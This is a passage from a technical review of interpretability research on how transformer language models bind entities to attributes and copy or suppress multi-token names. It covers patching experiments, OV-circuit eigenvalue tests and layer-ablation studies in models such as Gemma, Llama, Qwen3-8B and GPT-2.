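- Reflexive: a pointer to the answer token itself, which works only if that token occurs in the prompt.

On an ordinary prompt, all three lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers patch the last token between two prompts with the same words in different arrangements:

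| Place in the list | Prompt that receives the patch | Prompt that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |

The receiving prompt asks what Tim loves, so its normal answer is "tea". The supplying prompt asks what Ann loves, and its answer is "pie". Ann comes second in the supplying prompt, so positional information leads to "jam", the second item in the receiving prompt. Lexical information leads to "ale", which is what Ann loves in the receiving prompt. A reflexive pointer leads to "pie". If the answer stays "tea", the patch has had no effect.

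"Pie" is also the answer to the supplying prompt, so the patch might have carried over the answer itself. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the supplying prompt with "cod", which did not occur in the receiving prompt. The patched model did not output "cod" when they patched the layer used for their main tests, but it did when they patched the next layer. The earlier vector therefore contained a pointer that needed a matching token in the receiving prompt, and the later one contained the answer.

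### Why the middle of a list is different

With 20 groups, positional information almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the remaining answers came from nearby groups, as if the model had stored only an approximate position. Likewise, a simple classifier could easily identify the first and last groups from the vectors, but it often confused those in the middle.

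The researchers tested lists of every length from 3 to 20. As the list grew, position stayed reliable for the first and last groups but became less useful in the middle. Padding the shorter lists to the length of the longest changed little, so the number of groups mattered more than the number of tokens. The decline in the middle also explains the earlier results, since a list of two or three pairs has hardly any middle.

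The mechanism that took over in the middle depended on the answer's position within its group. Many of the tasks had three items per group, such as a musician, a style and an instrument. The reflexive mechanism contributed most when the answer was the first item, and the lexical one contributed most when it was the last. Both contributed when the answer was in between.

This is again because the model cannot attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", it can mark "tea" with "Tim", so it can answer a question about Tim by finding the token marked with his name. It cannot mark "Tim" with "tea", because "tea" has not appeared yet. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model first has to attend from the second "tea" to the earlier one, which holds a pointer to "Tim".

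Gur-Arieh and colleagues confirmed this difference by blocking attention in Gemma 2 2B on a version of the box task. When the answer came before the word named in the question, stopping that word from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it in layers 8 to 12 cut accuracy to 6%. When the answer came second, accuracy was still 90% after they blocked the word's attention to all the earlier items in every layer. Lexical lookup can start from the word in the question alone, without the extra retrieval step that the reflexive pointer needs.

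The same general pattern appeared in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The percentages apply to cases where the mechanisms conflict, so they don't show how often a model normally uses each one. When the researchers made positional information agree with one of the other two mechanisms, the model consistently chose the group that both indicated.

### Predicting the mixture

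The researchers also wrote a formula for the score of each candidate answer. If the positional, lexical and reflexive information point to groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, the score of the answer in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\mathrm{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\bigl(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\bigr) + w_{\mathrm{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\mathrm{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

The first term is a bell curve centered on $i_P$, with a width $\sigma$ that depends on the place in the list. Each of the other two terms raises the score of one group by an amount that also depends on its place. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

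For Gemma 2 2B on the music task with 20 groups, the researchers ran 150 patches for each combination of the three places and averaged the results, which gave 8,000 distributions. They fitted the formula to 70% of them and kept the rest for validation and testing. The table compares the predictions with the model's average behaviour. A score of 1 means that the two distributions are identical:

| Prediction | Answer first in its group | In the middle | Last |
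|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Only positional, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Only positional, one exact place | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| All groups equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The combined formula scored 0.92–0.95 in the other tests, which included a Qwen model and a second task. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare its average of 0.95 with 0.44 for the earlier view that the model uses position alone. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier view, since a prediction that puts all its probability on one exact position can score worse than a uniform guess. Allowing position to be imprecise raises the average to about 0.76, and the other two mechanisms account for the rest of the improvement.

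The score also measures similarity between average distributions, so 0.95 doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. With 20 groups, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers, most of them separate weights for each place in the list. It describes how strongly each kind of information counts, but not which heads use that information.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested longer texts by putting unrelated sentences between the groups. The pattern stayed much the same at first, but at around 10,000 tokens of filler, lexical matching had become weaker and positional information had become very vague for most of the first half of the list. They suggest that this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long prompts.

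### What "position" means in these models

"Position" could mean a token's number, a pair's place in the list, or an arbitrary tag. The evidence best supports place in the list. Filler words change the token numbers but barely affect the ordering scale, which is evidence against the first reading. Arbitrary tags would not explain why shifting a vector moves the answer from the first item to the second and then the third, or why so many wrong answers come from neighbouring groups.

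Binding IDs and ordering IDs could well be the same information, at least in simple lists. One result of Feng and Steinhardt seems to count against this. Their models use rotary encoding, which let the researchers change a token's apparent position without changing its content. Moving the two names past each other made almost no difference to the answers. Moving the countries had a small effect, mainly because the model favoured whichever country seemed to come later. Feng and Steinhardt call this position independence. But the model had already stored its tags when they moved the tokens, and a tag that means "second" keeps that meaning when its token moves.

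This kind of position also differs from the fixed slots in small models, because the large models can determine it only after finding where the name in the question appears in the list. That is content lookup, as in the hand-built pointer circuit, even though the result is a position in the list.

| Mechanism in large models | Closest small-model circuit | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Pointer | Points to a place in the list instead of a token position |
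| Lexical | Label matching | May involve many heads |
| Reflexive | Pointer | Identifies the answer token itself instead of its position |

The lexical mechanism is the most similar to the induction circuit, because it relies on a value that carries its label. But nobody has shown that ordinary induction heads perform it in these models, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched whole residual-stream vectors rather than individual heads. They also added more entities rather than more attributes per entity, so they did not test a record with one person and 20 attributes, which has a similar structure if each label takes the place of a name.

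*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) studies how models represent relations between entities. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) treats binding IDs, ordering IDs and the entity-tracking circuit as parts of the same mechanism. It applies similar tests to texts in which one entity appears in several "mental spaces", a linguistics term for situations such as reality and what someone believes.

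## How the tokens of a name are written to the output

To make "Oslo" the next word, the head must both attend to it and write a vector into the residual stream that the unembedding matrix turns into a high score for "Oslo". For a value of several tokens, such as "Emily Dickinson", the model has to do this more than once.

### From an attended token to a score

Suppose a head gives the token $x_j$ a share $a_j$ of its attention. Leaving out the rescaling steps, it changes the logit of each possible output $y$ by

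$$\Delta_y = \sum_j a_j\, M_{y,x_j}, \qquad M = W_U W_O W_V W_E,$$

where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. $M$ is the OV table from the first section, and its diagonal holds the effect of each token on its own score. If the diagonal entry for "Oslo" is 6 and the head puts 90% of its attention there, the logit of "Oslo" rises by 5.4. That multiplies its odds against a word the head doesn't affect by about 220.

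The size of these entries matters as well as their pattern. In the hand-built label-matching circuit, every diagonal entry is 1. Even with perfect attention, "Oslo" gets a logit of 1 and the other seven words get 0, which gives "Oslo" a probability of only 28%. Multiplying $W_O$ in layer 2 by 10 raises this above 99.9%.

*In-Context Algebra* (2025) describes a copying head in a model trained on algebraic facts such as "kc = f". When the same fact appears again, the head attends to the earlier "f" and directly raises the logit for "f". When there is nothing to copy, the head often attends to its own position and promotes no token strongly.

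In a deeper model, the embedding may be the wrong starting point for such tables. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) built their tables for GPT-2 small from the output of the first layer's MLP instead. Removing the original embeddings from the residual stream after that MLP lowered the model's loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

The unembedding matrix can also be an obstacle. According to *To See the Unseen* (2026), a model has difficulty copying tokens it never saw in training because it has learned not to generate them. The paper's proposed remedy is separate copying heads with a shortcut to the input embeddings.

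### The eigenvalue test

With 50,000 tokens, the table is too large to check by eye, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a number to summarize it. An eigenvector of $M$ is a mixture of tokens that $M$ maps to logits in the same proportions, multiplied by the eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue therefore means, roughly, that the tokens in the mixture raise their own logits. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a head whose eigenvalues are nearly all positive probably didn't get them by chance.

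Three imaginary heads with a vocabulary of two words show what the test detects and what it misses:

| Head | Attending to "Oslo" | Attending to "Lima" | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Oslo +2, Lima +1 | Oslo +1, Lima +2 | 3 and 1 |
| B | Oslo +1, Lima +2 | Oslo +2, Lima +1 | 3 and −1 |
| C | Oslo −1, Lima +3 | Oslo −4, Lima +6 | 3 and 2 |

Head A copies the word it attends to, and both its eigenvalues are positive. Head B always promotes the other word, and it has a negative eigenvalue. Head C also passes the test for copying because both its eigenvalues are positive, but it promotes "Lima" whichever word it attends to, and attending to "Oslo" makes "Oslo" less likely.

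C passes the test because its two eigenvectors, "Oslo minus Lima" and "4 Oslo minus 3 Lima", are nearly parallel. Both also contain a negative amount of "Lima", which a head can't produce because attention weights are never negative. If the eigenvectors are at right angles, as in A, positive eigenvalues guarantee that each token raises its own score, but not that it raises its own score more than other tokens' scores.

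Adding up the diagonal doesn't help, since this sum always equals the sum of the eigenvalues. The sum is 4 for A, 2 for B and 5 for C, so C looks like the best copier. Counting the words that raise themselves more than they raise any other word gives the sensible answer here, with two for A, none for B and one for C. Elhage and colleagues considered all these measures and weren't convinced that any of them fully captures copying. They kept the eigenvalues because the results agreed with what they saw when they inspected the tables.

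Some useful kinds of copying are also off the diagonal. Many tokenisers treat "Ralph" as one token after a space but split it into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Elhage and colleagues found heads in one-layer models that attend from "R" back to the whole word and predict "alph". In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words.

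### Looking up a name and continuing it

"Emily Dickinson" is two tokens in the tokeniser of Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Take this prompt:

> author Emily Dickinson ; city Amherst ; query author

The label-matching circuit can produce the full name without any new parts, because each token it outputs becomes the query for the next step:

| End of the text so far | Token that carries a matching mark | Output |
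|---|---|---|
| query author | Emily | Emily |
| query author Emily | Dickinson | Dickinson |
| query author Emily Dickinson | ; | ; |

Only the first step is a lookup, which uses the attribute's label to choose between "Emily" and "Amherst". The second step continues a name the model has already begun, and it would work just as well with a different query. In the third step, the circuit ends the name by copying the separator after it.

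GPT-2 can continue a name without lookup. Given only "N", it predicts common endings such as "athan" and "ancy". After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it gives "athan" a much higher probability, as *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) reports. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) makes the same division in a hand-designed transformer, where one operation starts the next field and another continues the current one. Only the continuing operation corresponds to an induction head. But in the simple record above, an induction head can do both because the label comes directly before the value.

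Continuation can go wrong even after a correct lookup. In "author Emily Dickinson ; editor Emily Bronte ; query author", the circuit correctly outputs "Emily", but then "Dickinson" and "Bronte" both carry the mark "Emily" and each gets half of the attention. Matching a longer prefix solves this too, provided the prefix starts before the tokens that the names share. Here, "author Emily" matches only "Dickinson".

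*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) observed this kind of confusion in a small trained transformer with two heads in its first layer and one in its second. The model copied strings of two symbols, in which short sequences inevitably repeat. The second-layer head attended to the correct token but also to wrong ones nearby, at regular intervals. Because some first-layer heads attended to the special tokens around the string, the paper concludes that the model used both matching and position.

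### Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy meanings

Larger models can also copy a name of several tokens as a unit. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that do this in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The researchers tested heads with words like "waxwing", which one tokeniser splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They placed such a word after a string of random tokens and then repeated the string, so that the next token should be "w". They took a head's output at that point and patched it into a prompt whose first half contained unrelated tokens. They then supplied "w" and measured whether "ax" had become more likely. If it had, the head was probably carrying the whole word, because its output came from before "w" appeared. To find ordinary token-copying heads, they used random tokens instead of words and measured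 the probability of the next token.

The two rankings had little overlap. When the next word was "windowpane", the token heads attended to its first token, "window", while the concept heads attended to its last, "ane", where one would expect the meaning to be. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) points out that "Space" could be followed by "Needle" or "Station", so a model can only assemble information about the whole name at the end.

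For "Emily Dickinson", a concept head would attend to "Dickinson" when the next token should be "Emily". A plain copying table would promote the attended token, "Dickinson", one step too early. A later part of the network presumably has to convert the copied meaning into the name's first token, but the study doesn't trace that step.

The effects of single heads were tiny. The top concept head in Llama 2 7B, which scored about ten times as high as the next, raised the probability of the second token by only 0.11 percentage points. The better evidence comes from ablating many heads together. Feucht and colleagues gave the models lists of ten words to copy or transform, and replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads with averages. In Llama 2 7B the results were:

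| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Fails | Little effect |
| Copy English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Little effect | Accuracy falls |

The model can still copy English words when either its token heads or its concept heads are ablated, because both kinds of head can copy them. After the researchers ablated 32 token heads, Llama 2 7B paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat, and Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. They also copied the outputs of Llama 2 7B's concept heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian into one that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then output "child" in Chinese, so these heads seem to carry a meaning that isn't tied to one language.

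Feucht and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, but in Pythia 6.9B, ablating the token heads also damaged translation. They have no firm explanation, but they suggest that Pythia's two kinds of head may not have fully separated. Pythia was trained on about 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models. The word-list tasks scored only the first token of each word, so they measured how well a model starts a word rather than completes it.

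Later work has built on the distinction between concept heads and token heads. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) found that removing a small set of concept-copying heads caused large, consistent drops in accuracy on a concept-copying task with pronouns. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) summed the OV matrices of the top concept heads to extract a word's meaning from a vector, and those of the top token heads to extract its written form.

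In attribute lookup, a model could copy a city name by either route, but it needs the token heads to copy an account number or a random password.

### Which layers copy a name in Qwen3-8B

In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026), He, Liu and colleagues studied whole layers instead of heads in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. They inserted 100 well-known names into five templates, such as "The name printed on the badge is Orwell", and followed each with a question about the name. Half the names were one token long, and half were two tokens long, such as "Emily Dickinson".

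The researchers call one intervention attention lobotomy. It stops chosen positions from attending to the name by setting their attention weight on it to zero after the softmax, leaving their other weights unchanged. Blocking the name before the softmax would have increased all the other weights, and that increase could itself disturb the model.

The other, called genie-in-a-bottle, lets the model read the name only within a chosen window of layers. It takes three runs:

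1. Run the prompt with the real name up to the start of the window, and save the vector at the name.
2. Run the prompt with an unrelated token in place of the name. Insert the saved vector at the start of the window, and save the vector at the last position when the window ends.
3. Run the prompt with the unrelated token again, insert the second saved vector at the last position, and let the model finish.

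If the model still outputs the name, it must have read the name inside the window. With windows of 8, 10 or 12 layers, the model never output the name when the window was in the first half of the network. In the second half, success peaked or rose steeply around layer 20, collapsed near layer 24 for the two shorter windows, and recovered towards the end. Consistent with this, the lobotomy, which blocked eight layers at a time, did the most damage just after the midpoint and at the end, and almost none near layer 24 in four of the five templates.

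He, Liu and colleagues conclude that two groups of late layers are both necessary and sufficient for copying. The evidence for sufficiency is limited. The saved vector had already passed through the earlier layers, so these groups can read the name from it but haven't been shown to do all of the copying themselves. The window test also used only one-token names and four templates, and it excluded cases where an earlier step of the intervention had already led to a wrong name or garbled text. It counted "Albert" as a success for "Einstein". So for "Emily Dickinson", there is evidence that the late layers are necessary but none that they are sufficient.

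The researchers next stopped the surrounding words from attending to the name, but still let the last position attend to everything. Almost half the time, the model gave a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two templates it often gave a wrong answer, such as "Mouse" for "Nobel" when the prompt listed a mouse among other items. In those templates, the last position attended much less to the name. When the researchers restored that attention, the model again named the correct person nearly every time, though not always in the exact form.

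The words around the name seem to help the model find and reproduce it. Letting them attend to the name only in layers 5 and 6 restored many exact answers. They mostly didn't hold a second copy of the name, since nearly every answer was wrong when the last position could attend to them but not to the name itself.

When the model answers "George" for "Orwell", a concept route seems to be working without a token route. The model can give this answer only because it learned in training who Orwell was. With an invented name, it would have no other form of the name to give. Each prompt also contained only one person's name, so the prompts tested copying with hardly any lookup.

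All these results come from one model, Qwen3-8B, so the weak region near layer 24 could be a feature of its design or an accident of its training. He, Liu and colleagues didn't examine individual heads, so one can't assume that the two groups of layers correspond to concept heads and token heads.

### Heads that lower a score

Some heads do the opposite of copying, an effect McDougall and colleagues call copy suppression. In GPT-2 small, the phrase "All's fair in love and" leads the earlier layers to predict "love" again. A head near the end of the network then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

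Both halves of the mechanism are visible in the head's weights. In the OV table, for 85% of tokens, the token the head attends to is among the ten whose scores fall most. In the QK table, the query comes from the word the model is currently predicting, and for 96% of the vocabulary that word's strongest match is itself. To test the account on ordinary web text, the researchers removed everything except this behaviour from the head's direct output, which preserved 77% of its effect. A stricter version that reduced the query to the predicted word alone preserved only 25%. The researchers can't say exactly when the head becomes active.

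This head is one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. It lowers the model's loss across ordinary text, but it makes the right answer less likely on the IOI task, so a search for heads that help on that task would discard it or class it as harmful.

Suppression also makes ablation understate a copying head's importance. If a copying head adds 3 to the logit of "Mary" and a later head responds by subtracting 1, together they add 2. Ablating the copying head leaves the later head with nothing to suppress, so the logit falls by only 2 instead of 3. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation after ablating GPT-2 small's name movers to its two suppressing heads. Backup heads account for part of the rest. Path patching can separate these effects.

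The balance between copying and suppression changes during training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed Pythia models on the IOI task and found that the models temporarily perform worse than chance. After 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name only 32% of the time. Some of its heads were already copying the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin swapped the name that these heads read at its first mention, the heads' output followed the new name.

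The head that would later do most to suppress the repeated name gave it only 0.9% of its attention at this stage, but 85% a thousand steps later. Inserting this head's final weights into the early model raised the model's accuracy to 69%. The development of copying before suppression fits one of McDougall and colleagues' guesses, that suppressing heads form to restrain cruder copying that develops earlier. Dahiya and Blondin leave open why the copying comes first.

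### What small transformers have been shown to do

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, found a simple behavior similar to copy suppression in a model with one layer, two heads and no MLP. The model sorted lists of ten numbers by repeatedly copying the next larger one. On standard lists, the two heads copied different numbers. When the numbers in each list were closer together and more evenly spaced, one head copied every number and the other lowered the scores of the same numbers.

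The second head is in the same layer as the first, so it can't respond to the first head's predictions the way the GPT-2 head responds to those of earlier heads. Ablating the second head left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss slightly. The head also made the model more confident, whereas the GPT-2 head makes its model less confident. The second head's OV table resembles the GPT-2 head's, but its role seems to be different.

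Copying through the OV circuit is well established in one- and two-layer models, and so is continuation, for example in Song and colleagues' two-layer model. The evidence for concept heads comes from models with billions of parameters, and a small model trained on arbitrary one-token values would not need them. The groups of late layers have no obvious counterpart in a two-layer network.

Most of the small lookup models in this report output one-token values, so they don't show how a model moves from looking up a name to continuing it. A small model trained on records like the one with Emily Dickinson and Emily Bronte would test this directly. If it output "Emily" correctly but then confused the surnames, the continuation would have failed after a successful lookup.
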